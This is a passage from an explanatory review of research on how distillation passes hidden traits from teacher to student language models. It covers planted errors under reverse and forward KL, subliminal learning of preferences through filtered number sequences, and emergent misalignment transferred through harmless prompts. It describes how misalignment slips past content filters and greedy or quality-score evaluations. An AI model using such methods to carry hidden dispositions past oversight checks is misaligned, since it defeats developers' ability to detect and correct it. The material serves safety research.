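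Now take a choice between an error and a valid alternative. The student makes the error with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$. Write $\operatorname{logit} p$ for the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The grades of the two options differ by $\operatorname{logit} q - \operatorname{logit} p$, and the alternative's logit moves as far as the error's in the opposite direction. Each visit to the choice therefore moves the student's log-odds by

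$$\text{reverse KL: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\big(\operatorname{logit} q-\operatorname{logit} p\big) \qquad\qquad \text{forward KL: } 2\eta\,(q-p)$$

If the student makes the error with probability $p = 0.0007$ and the teacher with probability $q = 0.2$, their log-odds are −7.26 and −1.39. Reverse KL initially raises the student's log-odds at a rate of $2\eta \times 0.0007 \times 0.9993 \times 5.88 = 0.008\eta$, and forward KL at $2\eta \times 0.1993 = 0.4\eta$, which is 48 times as fast. The student gets a grade of +5.65 when it makes the error, but this happens only once in about 1,400 visits. Otherwise it gets −0.22 for the valid alternative, which hardly affects a choice it is almost certain to make.

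| Student's probability of the error | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The gap narrows as the student starts to make the error. If these equations held exactly, raising the error rate from 0.07 per cent to 10 per cent would take about 11 times as many visits with reverse KL as with forward KL. Starting from 0.007 per cent, it would take about 50 times as many.

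Reverse KL is good at removing what the student does too often but poor at adding what it hardly does at all. *STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. When the student gives a token a probability of 0.699 and the teacher gives it 0.020, reverse KL pushes the token's logit down by 0.95, compared with 0.68 for forward KL. When the student gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.200, reverse KL pushes the logit up by 0.007, compared with 0.199 for forward KL.

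### An error the students almost never made

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ErrOPD* by planting errors in teachers. The models had to score eight items, such as products or customer reviews, and return a JSON list with one entry per item. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on lists that stopped after the seventh item with probability 0.2. The teachers then ended the list early in 19 to 22 per cent of their samples. Before distillation, the students did so in at most one of 808 samples.

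The students then trained on their own text for 42 updates of 128 prompts each. The reverse-KL version used sampled-token grades, and the forward-KL version trained the student at every position on one token drawn from the teacher. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the student's error rate.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
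| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

The text-only column is less directly comparable, because those students started from an earlier checkpoint and trained for 71 updates. When Li and colleagues matched the starting point and number of updates (42) for Qwen3, text-only training added 10.1 points.

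How often the teacher made the error had little effect on reverse KL. With a Qwen3 teacher that made the error in 78 per cent of its samples, reverse KL passed on nothing in 42 updates, while forward KL added 62.8 points. The two methods also differed in this way when the teacher repeated an item's ID in the middle of the list, and when it put a wrong number in a database query.

Reverse KL did teach the students, so weaker learning overall probably doesn't explain why they barely picked up the early close. It reduced the Qwen3 student's overall mismatch with its teacher by about 9 per cent, mostly at the tokens that gave the scores. At the decision to close the list, the mismatch fell by less than 1 per cent, compared with 72 to 80 per cent under forward KL. Li and colleagues also tried both methods on a weaker student that had more to learn. Over 210 updates, reverse KL raised that student's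 ranking quality from 0.598 to 0.688 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the student never closed the list early in 12,000 samples. The forward-KL students came to make the error about as often as the teacher.

Students trained with forward KL learned to depart from correct behaviour more readily than they learned what the teacher wrote when it did so. One teacher followed some of its database queries with a fixed sentence. Forward-KL students kept writing after the query more often than the teacher did, but never produced the sentence. Another teacher sometimes replaced an ID with a particular ten-token string. Forward-KL students wrote false IDs in 12.3 per cent of samples, but never that string. When the training text is written by the student, the student is trained on the later tokens of such a string only after it has written the earlier ones.

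### Enlarging the gradient at one decision

Decisions about whether to close after the seventh item made up 0.6 per cent of positions in the Qwen3 student's text. They supplied about 0.1 per cent of the total gradient under reverse KL and 5 to 14 per cent under forward KL. To test whether the smaller gradient caused the difference in results, Li and colleagues used full-vocabulary reverse KL but scaled up the gradient at those decisions to the size it would have had under forward KL. They did not change its direction or the gradients at other positions.

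| Training for 42 updates | Qwen3 error rate | Llama error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.05% | 0% |
| Reverse KL, enlarged at the decision | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Forward KL | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| Forward KL, reduced at the decision | 8.8% | 0% |

Enlarging reverse KL's gradient at one decision was enough to pass the error on. The Qwen3 student made the error in 7.2 per cent of samples when that gradient was tripled, and in 17 per cent when it was multiplied by ten. Reverse KL's protection against the error is therefore fragile, and a developer could remove it by accident. Mixing just 5 per cent forward KL into the loss passed the error on in 9.6 per cent of samples.

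The Qwen3 result in the last row shows that the size of the gradient at the decision doesn't fully determine how much of the error passes on. Even after the reduction, forward KL passed on about half as much as before, so its updates at other positions must also have affected the decision. This is also why the two-way equations fail as a forecast, since they treat each prefix separately while a real student uses the same weights for all of them. In the Qwen3 experiments, the change at a prefix didn't depend on the student's initial probability of the error there. A version of the equation fitted to one experiment predicted that reverse KL would add 9.3 points at ten times the normal learning rate, but five runs added 0.1 on average. The equations correctly predict which objective passes on the error quickly and where training should settle, but not how long it takes.

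### When the error gets through anyway

With longer training, some students acquired the error. Over 210 updates, three of eight Qwen3 runs with sampled-token grades ended with error rates of 17 to 20 per cent, close to the teacher's rate. The other five made at most one error in 800 samples at each checkpoint. Training pushes the student towards the error more strongly as the student makes it more often, which may explain why no run settled at a rate in between.

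On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs came to make the error about as often as the teacher. On the customer-review task, neither family made the error at any checkpoint in its eight runs. Li and colleagues don't know why the families differ. Reverse KL can delay an error without blocking it, but for some models and errors the delay is longer than anyone has tested.

A student that already makes the error, even very rarely, can acquire it within the original 42 updates. Li and colleagues prepared students that made the error at different rates, then trained them with reverse KL.

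| Student | Starting error rate | Points added in 42 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.014% | 0 |
| | 0.051% | 1.0 |
| | 0.11% | 11.7 |
| | 1.3% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.087% | 0.1 |
| | 0.33% | 14.7 |

A Qwen3 student starts to pick up the error quickly once it already makes the error somewhere between once in 2,000 samples and once in 900. The unmodified Qwen3 student made the error in 0.011 per cent of a very large sample, or about once in 9,000, which is about a tenth of the higher rate.

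Training on a frequent decision can also pass on a rare one. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen3 student that often ran past the end of the list and never closed it early. Reverse KL from the faulty teacher corrected the overrun but added 9.0 points of early closing. A teacher without the fault corrected the overrun just as well and passed on almost no early closing. Training the student to close the list after the eighth item probably also made it more likely to close after the seventh, where only the faulty teacher's grades encouraged the error. Li and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment may also spread through training on frequent decisions.

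Some developers try to push a student beyond its teacher by exaggerating the difference between the teacher and the student's starting model. For a student that starts with a 0.07 per cent chance of the early close, moderate exaggeration raises the target from 20 to 72 per cent. The error still passed on within 42 updates in only one run, because a more extreme target doesn't remove the student-probability factor. In the student that started at 1.3 per cent, the chance of the early close rose by 48.1 points with the same setting, instead of 19.8.

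Planted errors may also be a poor guide to how a teacher's natural habits pass to a student. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times the training budget, Li and colleagues tracked phrases typical of the teacher. For phrases that never appeared in 1,024 samples from the starting student, the student typically closed 97 per cent of the gap to the teacher's rate. How rare a phrase was at the start was almost unrelated to whether the student adopted it. However, some of these absent phrases may have been no rarer at the start than the planted list error, which the Qwen3 student acquired from a rate of 0.11 per cent. A student that uses a phrase in 0.15 per cent of its answers still has about a one in five chance of never producing it in 1,024 samples. Most of the phrases were also made of words the student already used.

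### A teacher that reasons in Spanish

A student may not pick up a habit even if the teacher always shows it. Piskorz and colleagues told a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher to reason only in Spanish, then used it to train 1.5-billion-parameter students on science questions. They tested forward and reverse KL, each on teacher-written and student-written text, and had another model identify the language of 1,000 responses per student. The student trained with reverse KL on student-written text kept mostly to English, while the other three switched almost completely to Spanish.

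Reverse KL alone therefore didn't protect the student. In teacher-written text, most prefixes are already in Spanish, and the student gives Spanish words a reasonable probability there, so the student-probability factor is no longer small. Piskorz and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the teacher may continue an English prefix in English despite its instruction. If so, the student was partly matching what the teacher would do with English text. The list experiments better separate the effect of the student-probability factor from that of a change in the teacher's behaviour, because the teacher still favoured the error at the relevant point in the student's text. The Spanish experiment also had only one training run per condition.

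Reverse KL also seems to teach new facts poorly, since a student usually gives little probability to an answer it doesn't know. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports that reverse KL on student-written text raised competition mathematics scores by 6.47 points but did not improve recall of recent facts. Forward KL restored much of the factual transfer, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text.

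### What the student never tries, it may never find out

Sampled-token grading has a further problem that even a perfect training algorithm would not fix. Suppose the teacher favours one unusual word out of 1,000 that the student could write. Each grade covers only the word the student wrote, so the student may have to write hundreds of others before it produces the favoured one. A sample of the teacher's own text would show that word immediately.

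Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that this can be expensive. If the student writes the text and sees only the teacher's probability for its own tokens, the number of responses it needs can grow by a factor of roughly

$$\min\{|\mathcal{A}|,\ |\Pi|,\ e^{B}\}$$

compared with seeing all the probabilities. Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible tokens, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate students, and $e^{B}$ is the most by which any candidate's probability for a response can exceed the teacher's. Under the same limit on probabilities, teacher-written text avoids the extra cost even if the teacher reveals only its probability for each token it wrote. These are worst-case results about the best possible learner, so they don't predict how many responses a particular language model needs.

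Full probabilities solve this information problem, but the gradient is still multiplied by the student's probability. In the list experiments, full-vocabulary reverse KL included the teacher's probability of closing early at every visit, yet it passed on almost nothing in 42 updates. It did help later, and all five Qwen3 runs had acquired the error by update 84.

### Why greedy tests miss inherited errors

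Developers often test a model with greedy decoding, which can miss rare errors because it always picks the most probable token. If a student closes the list early 20 per cent of the time, the probability of continuing is about 80 per cent, so greedy decoding continues the list. If the probabilities are similar for every prompt, the error won't appear in any greedy output until its probability passes 50 per cent. After forward-KL training, the Qwen3 student produced valid lists in 99.7 per cent of greedy outputs, even though it made the teacher's error in 13.4 per cent of ordinary samples. The share of valid greedy outputs did fall by a few percentage points for Llama and Olmo, so greedy tests sometimes show signs of the error.

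Quality scores can also hide the problem. Li and colleagues examined 13 groups of checkpoints, each containing both healthy and failing models. In eight groups, the checkpoint with the best ranking score on readable outputs was a failing one, about twice as often as with random choice. When unreadable outputs counted as zero, the top-scoring checkpoint was never a failing one.

A student that makes an error 0.37 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of making none in 808 independent samples, so finding none rules out rates above about 0.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This doesn't show that the student is safe from a teacher's error, because the Qwen3 student acquired the early close from a starting rate of 0.11 per cent.

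The 808 samples also came from only 202 prompts, four per prompt, and samples from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If each prompt either always or never triggered the error, there would be only 202 independent observations, and the lowest error rate they could rule out would rise to about 1.5 per cent.

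## How can a disposition pass through text that never shows it?

A teacher told to love owls continues a list of numbers slightly differently from a teacher told to love cats, and a student trained on enough of the owl-loving teacher's numbers can come to prefer owls too. Researchers call this subliminal learning. It is possible because a disposition usually affects more than the answers that display it. It also slightly shifts the probabilities of ordinary choices, such as which digit comes next, and text sampled from the teacher reflects those shifts.

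### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026. In their main experiment, the teacher was an OpenAI model instructed to love owls and think about them all the time. The researchers gave it short lists of numbers to continue, and a filter discarded any response containing anything except correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, the student named owls over 60 per cent of the time, against a baseline of about 12 per cent.

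The researchers also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts two other tests by Cloud and colleagues. When they shuffled all the teacher's numbers across its responses, much less of the preference passed to the students, although the students saw exactly the same numbers. They also found no transfer between models that started training from different random weights.

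In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on models anyone can download, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the models in the original study. They confirmed the effect but found that it varied by preference and by model. Qwen2.5-7B students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him as their favourite politician in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control students. Training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen students less likely to name those animals. Ministral 8B students acquired almost none of their teachers' preferences.

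They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from a neutral teacher's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they concluded that the two sets were not meaningfully separable. That is true of single sequences, but if the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.53 means that the averages differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This difference is about ten times the standard error of the average over 10,000 sequences, the size of the students' training set.

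More data makes the trait clearer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that students trained on a small number of sequences often picked up a preference close to the teacher's, such as lions instead of tigers. With 1,000 sequences, the teacher's preferred animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 animals. With 40,000, it did so for 14. Repeating sequences was less effective than adding new ones. When training was fixed at 60,000 examples, the preference was stronger when more of those examples were distinct.

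### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, copying a teacher's outputs on any inputs moves a student towards the teacher. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights of both models. The teacher takes a small step $\epsilon\Delta$ that lowers its loss on some task, such as naming owls. The student then takes one gradient step to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as number prompts. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the outputs on those inputs for a small change in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\epsilon J\Delta$. If the student minimises the squared difference, its step points in the direction

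$$\Delta_S \approx \epsilon J^\top J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta \approx \epsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the product is positive and both steps are small enough, the student's loss on the teacher's task also falls, so the student becomes more likely to name owls without seeing any examples about them. A similar argument applies to cross-entropy on the teacher's full probabilities, and sampled tokens give the same step on average.

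The proof requires the teacher and student to start with identical weights, because otherwise the student's outputs depend on its weights through a different matrix and the product can be negative. It also assumes the teacher is only one small gradient step from the start and the student takes one small step of plain gradient descent. It holds for any inputs but doesn't establish how large the effect will be. The effect is zero if the teacher's step doesn't change the outputs on those inputs.

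The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, because the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instruction, so $\Delta$ was zero. The theorem better fits experiments in which the teacher learned its preference by fine-tuning, although those involved many steps.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the clearest match, a small image network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with one set of outputs, while a second set, the ghost outputs, received no training. A student with the same starting weights then learned to copy only the ghost outputs, on images of random noise, and also learned something about digits. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that Cloud and colleagues saw the effect in such networks after a single step of plain gradient descent.

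### Where the text differs

One early explanation for the language-model results was token entanglement, the idea that raising the probability of a certain number also raises the probability of "owl" because the model's output layer links the two. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) trained students without the entangled tokens and found that they still picked up the preference. They traced the transfer to divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens.

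Suppose the owl-loving teacher has written "412, 5" and would most likely write 3 next, while a cat-loving teacher given the same prefix would most likely write 7. The 3 is then a divergence token. Schrodi and colleagues kept such tokens in the students' input but excluded them from the training loss. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated the effect.

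Divergence tokens are rare. In *Imprinting* (2026), they made up about 2 per cent of the positions in responses from two Qwen3-32B teachers, one inclined to accept harm and the other to avoid it. A developer could not easily filter them out with a list of words, because they depended on both the context and the teacher. For the harm-avoiding teacher, they were concentrated among function words such as "the", while for the other teacher, content words had the highest rate of divergence tokens.

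Some of the masking result follows from the definition of divergence tokens. If teachers always write their most likely token, then wherever an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write the same token, that token contains no information about which of them wrote it. The divergence tokens must therefore contain all of that information. But knowing where the information is doesn't explain why learning to write 3 instead of 7 should change a model's favourite animal.

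### A direction in the model's activations

Blank and colleagues propose an answer. A language model's activations are the numbers it computes inside its layers while it processes text. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, called a steering vector, can push the model's behaviour in a particular direction. They measured how much the owl-style instruction shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how much fine-tuning shifted the student's:

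$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(x\text{ with the trait instruction}) - h_0(x\text{ with a neutral one})\big]$$

$$v_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(x\text{ with a neutral one}) - h_0(x\text{ with a neutral one})\big]$$

Here $x$ is a number prompt, and $h_0$ and $h_S$ give the activations of the original model and the trained student. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 10,000 number sequences per student. During training, the student's shift became closely aligned with the teacher's, while the alignment for control students stayed around 0.1, where 1 means identical directions. Blank and colleagues then intervened on each vector.

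| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove $v_T$ while the instructed teacher writes its numbers | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Add $v_T$ to a teacher with no instruction | Students acquire the preference |
| Add $v_S$ to the original model | It expresses the preference far more often |
| Reset the student's activations along $v_S$ to their original values | More than half of the preference disappears |

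On this account, a single vector makes the model talk about owls and also changes which digits it chooses, in ways that mean nothing to a reader. The filter removes every mention of owls but leaves the digits. The student learns the vector because it helps predict the digits, and it acquires the liking for owls as a result. Students even learned random vectors from the teachers' numbers, though these vectors didn't produce any recognisable trait.

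The account also explains why some traits fail to pass on. Blank and colleagues added teachers' vectors for 16 animals directly to the original model. The better a teacher's vector worked, the more of the preference students acquired, with a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect, and the students didn't learn the preference either.

An experiment that limited this movement during training provides further support. Liu and colleagues used a student's log-probabilities, instead of its activations, to estimate how far it had moved along a trait direction, and penalised movement beyond a set range. The penalty cut the rate of malicious answers from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. A single direction is only part of the explanation, though. In Qwen, adding $v_S$ did not fully reproduce the students'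 preference for cats, and removing it did not eliminate the preference.

The direction account describes the change inside the student, and divergence tokens are the parts of the text that cause it, so the two explanations are compatible. Tang and colleagues question how useful steering is for prediction. Among 102 teachers that all favoured dogs, those whose vectors steered better also passed on more of the preference, with a correlation of 0.80. But this relationship disappeared once they accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred dogs, which is easier to measure. Blank and colleagues compared different animals, so the finding doesn't refute their prediction about which traits pass on.

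### How much depends on the training settings

Most of these experiments fine-tuned students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Its rank sets how many independent directions the addition can change. Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks, around 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and not at all when they trained every weight. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained every weight, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's step separately.

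Later experiments contradict both as general rules. In Tang and colleagues' study, plain gradient descent with LoRA passed on preferences at least as strongly as Adam, but needed a learning rate several hundred times higher. When they trained every weight, Adam failed at all eight learning rates they tried, while plain gradient descent worked. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also found that adaptive optimisers weren't strictly necessary when a steering vector gave the teacher its bias. They cite Lawrence Feng, who found transfer at every LoRA rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data. Because training settings strongly affect how much passes on, a failure to transfer under one set of them is weak evidence that a teacher's data is harmless.

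How often a student shows a learned preference also depends on the test prompt. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained students under Qwen's standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". When tested under the same instruction, the students favoured wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers, against a baseline of 8.9 per cent. The rate fell to 19.9 per cent when the instruction named ChatGPT instead, and to 12.9 per cent with no instruction. Applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. A developer who tests a student under a different opening instruction could therefore miss a preference that its users would see.

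### What number frequencies carry

Tang and colleagues ran the most detailed study of what the student needs from its teacher. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose versions differ in starting weights and training data. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. In the text-only experiments, they fine-tuned each teacher on 50 statements such as "My favorite animal is the dog", had it write number sequences, and trained students on 10,000 of those sequences. They measured transfer as the probability a student gives to the teacher's animal when completing similar statements it has not seen, minus the same probability for a control student.

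To see whether the order of the numbers matters, they replaced every number in a set of neutral sequences with a random draw. The draws followed the frequencies of the first numbers in the biased teacher's responses, but each was independent of the prompt and of the numbers around it. For dogs in Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, students of the real sequences gave "dog" a probability of 73.0 per cent. Students of the random sequences gave it 45.9 per cent, and control students 1.1 per cent. The random sequences thus retained

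$$\frac{45.9-1.1}{73.0-1.1} = 62\%$$

of the transfer. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, the figure ranged from 40 to 92 per cent. When the researchers kept the same set of frequencies but assigned them to different numbers with as many digits, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons. So it matters which numbers the teacher favours, and not just how strongly it favours a few.

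These percentages probably overstate how much of the original signal the frequencies hold. The fine-tuned teachers tended to stop early and wrote little more than one number per response, while the random sequences contained about ten. With one random number per response, retention for dogs was 29 per cent.

In four OLMo models, the random sequences retained only 5 to 36 per cent of a preference for elephants. Shuffling, which also preserves frequencies, had removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. A number's place in the sequence therefore seems to matter more in those models than in Pythia, but the experiments also used different animals and training settings.

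### When the probabilities name the animal

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation with the teacher's full output probabilities (soft labels) rather than sampled text (hard labels). These teachers learned to prefer an animal, such as the bear, from about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned its popularity in passing. Each student wrote continuations of ordinary web pages, articles and forum posts, and training moved it towards the teacher's probabilities using full-vocabulary reverse KL. The software discarded any continuation that mentioned an animal. The control students had teachers trained on similar documents without animals.

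Soft labels were more reliable than text alone and needed less training. After about 5,000 continuations, every student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than its control did, with median gains of 9 to 31 percentage points depending on the animal. The text-only students trained on 10,000 sequences per pass, often for several passes, and their results varied widely. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90 per cent of the soft-label transfer that 20,000 texts did.

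The teachers and texts differed between the two sets of experiments, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the signal. However, on-policy distillation also passed on the preference from a teacher used in the number experiments. Every student preferred bears more than its control did, whether it trained on its own text or existing text, and with either forward or reverse KL. The full probabilities therefore seem to matter more here than who writes the text.

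A preference for bears can alter the teacher's probabilities throughout a text, which gives the student many chances to learn it. The planted list errors depended on one decision in each response, so the student had far fewer chances to learn them, and reverse KL on student-written text hardly passed them on.

Even if a text never mentions bears, the teacher gives "bear" some probability at every position, and a student trained on the full vocabulary learns from that probability. Words related to the target animal appeared among the biased teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. Tang and colleagues switched to forward KL and kept only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each position to measure how much this contributed.

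Transfer was greatest with the top 5 to 30 tokens, and was greater than with all 50,304, possibly because keeping only the top tokens inflates their probabilities in the student, including that of "bear" wherever it was among them. With a single token, training damaged the students too much for a useful comparison.

The researchers then set $K$ to 10 and removed 43 animal names from the loss. Transfer dropped sharply but stayed above zero when teacher and student were the same model. When the teacher was Pythia-160M and the student was the larger Pythia-410M, almost no transfer remained. The remaining transfer may partly reflect related words that the researchers did not remove.

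Sampled numbers and full probabilities pass on a hidden preference in different ways. A neutral teacher could have written any of the numbers in the owl-loving teacher's text, and the preference shows only in how often and where each number appears. With full probabilities, much of the signal is explicitly about the animal, even though the text never mentions it. Filtering the text for mentions of the animal does not stop the preference from passing on in either case.

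### Between models with different weights

In the text-only experiments, preferences passed between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, but far more weakly than between copies of one model. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
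|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Across sizes and families** | | |
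| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat all the controls than chance would explain. But the medians include only those students, so the typical gain across all students was even smaller. The strongest results between different Pythia models also tended to come from long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

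Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, though they helped a great deal in Pythia. This is compatible with the theorem, which proves only that they are sufficient under its assumptions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share the internal structures that turn a bias into a particular shift in the numbers, and that models with different starting weights will share these structures only if training on similar data produces them. The weak transfer between separately trained models suggests that training does produce some of these structures.

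With soft labels, students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 and Pythia with an OLMo model. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from a different model than from a teacher built from its own base model. This makes sense if much of the signal is the probability of the word "bear", which means the same thing in any model with that word in its vocabulary. By contrast, a slight preference for the number 412 may be connected with bears in only one model.

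Passing on a preference and acquiring one also turned out to be separate abilities. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of Pythia's original training. In the soft-label experiments, teachers from step 2,000 could pass the preference to students from later stages, but later teachers passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000. Between different models of the same size, swapping teacher and student could greatly change how much of the preference was passed on.

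The strength of a teacher's own preference doesn't determine how much of it a student inherits, either. When the synthetic documents mentioned bears near the beginning rather than the end, the teachers preferred bears about as strongly, but their students inherited much less of the preference. Documents written in the first person produced the most biased teachers but the least transfer. These experiments covered only one animal and one small model, so other models may respond differently.

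## With the same teacher, which method passes on the most?

When one teacher trains several students on the same prompts, logit distillation and on-policy distillation usually pass on more of its hidden behaviour than text-only distillation does. Which of those two passes on more depends on the behaviour and the training settings. The strong results for on-policy distillation are surprising because, in Li and colleagues' experiments, reverse KL on student-written text barely passed on the planted list errors.

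### Misaligned teachers and harmless prompts

Askin and colleagues made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as harmful medical advice. The 12 kinds combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Such fine-tuning makes a model misaligned well outside the narrow field, an effect called emergent misalignment. The students started from the same aligned model as their teachers.

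Distillation used 240 harmless prompts from 29 subjects, with up to five responses to each. In text-only and logit distillation, another model discarded any of the teacher's responses that missed the cut-off of 60 out of 100 for either alignment or coherence. On-policy distillation used sampled-token grades.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave misaligned answers, averaged over four teachers. The starting model's rate was 6.7 per cent and the teachers' average was 83.3 per cent.

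| Method | General prompts | Maths prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy, sampled-token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Logit | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On the general prompts, text-only students moved 66 per cent of the way from the starting model to the teachers, on-policy students 79 per cent and logit students 85 per cent. Filtering out visibly bad answers therefore gave little protection.

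The lead of logit over on-policy distillation disappeared when Askin and colleagues averaged over all 12 teachers and all 12 kinds of test question.

| Model | Teachers | Text-only | On-policy | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

Text-only distillation trailed output probabilities and on-policy grading by 10 to 13 points in every model. The gap can be wider for a learned skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student partly learned a teacher's input-output mapping from the teacher's output probabilities but nothing useful from its sampled tokens.

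On-policy students took longer to pick up the misalignment. In a separate set of Llama results, their misalignment rate was 34.8 per cent after one pass through the prompts and 42.2 per cent after three. The rate rose from 40.2 to 43.5 per cent for logit students and from 31.9 to 33.5 per cent for text-only students. A developer who stopped after one pass would have concluded that on-policy distillation was only slightly riskier than text-only.

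It isn't clear why sampled-token grading passed on about as much as logit distillation, since it gives the student much less information at each position. Askin and colleagues suggest that training on text the student is likely to write helps. But when they used logit distillation on responses sampled once from the aligned starting model, the students became about as misaligned as those trained on the teacher's text. Lower noise could partly explain why sampled-token grading passed on more than text-only distillation, since grades are zero wherever the student already matches its teacher, but the experiments don't test this.

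### What maths prompts still pass on

The maths runs used 31 times as many prompts as the general runs and about twice as many updates, yet passed on far less misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that maths answers give a model fewer chances to express misalignment, and so contain fewer tokens on which an aligned and a misaligned model would differ. They didn't count those tokens, but they had another model rate how much room each general prompt left for a coherent harmful answer. Models fine-tuned directly on harmful data gave more misaligned answers to prompts with more room.

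The figure of 31.8 per cent for logit distillation on maths comes from runs on all 7,500 problems in the dataset. A further comparison gives 28.0 per cent, from runs on a random 2,000. Most of the difference comes from one teacher, misaligned on sports advice, whose students averaged 38.8 per cent with the full set and 26.8 per cent with the subset. For each of the other three teachers, the two averages differ by less than 4 points.

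On the same 2,000 problems, Askin and colleagues also replaced the teacher's answers with the dataset's own solutions, so the teacher supplied only its probabilities for text it hadn't written. The students still reached 21.8 per cent, 15 points above the starting model.

The starting model is a better baseline here than it would be for text-only distillation. If the starting model were the teacher, it would match the student exactly, so the loss would be zero and the student would not change. A stricter control would use a teacher fine-tuned on harmless answers in the same narrow field, since some of the 15 points could come from any narrow fine-tuning.

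### Removing the student's misaligned answers

On-policy distillation might pass on misalignment by rewarding the few misaligned answers that the student already writes. To test this, Askin and colleagues had another model check the student's responses before each update and discard the bad ones, which removed 15 to 20 per cent of all responses. After three passes, the misalignment rates were nearly the same with and without this filter.

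| Model | All responses | Filtered responses |
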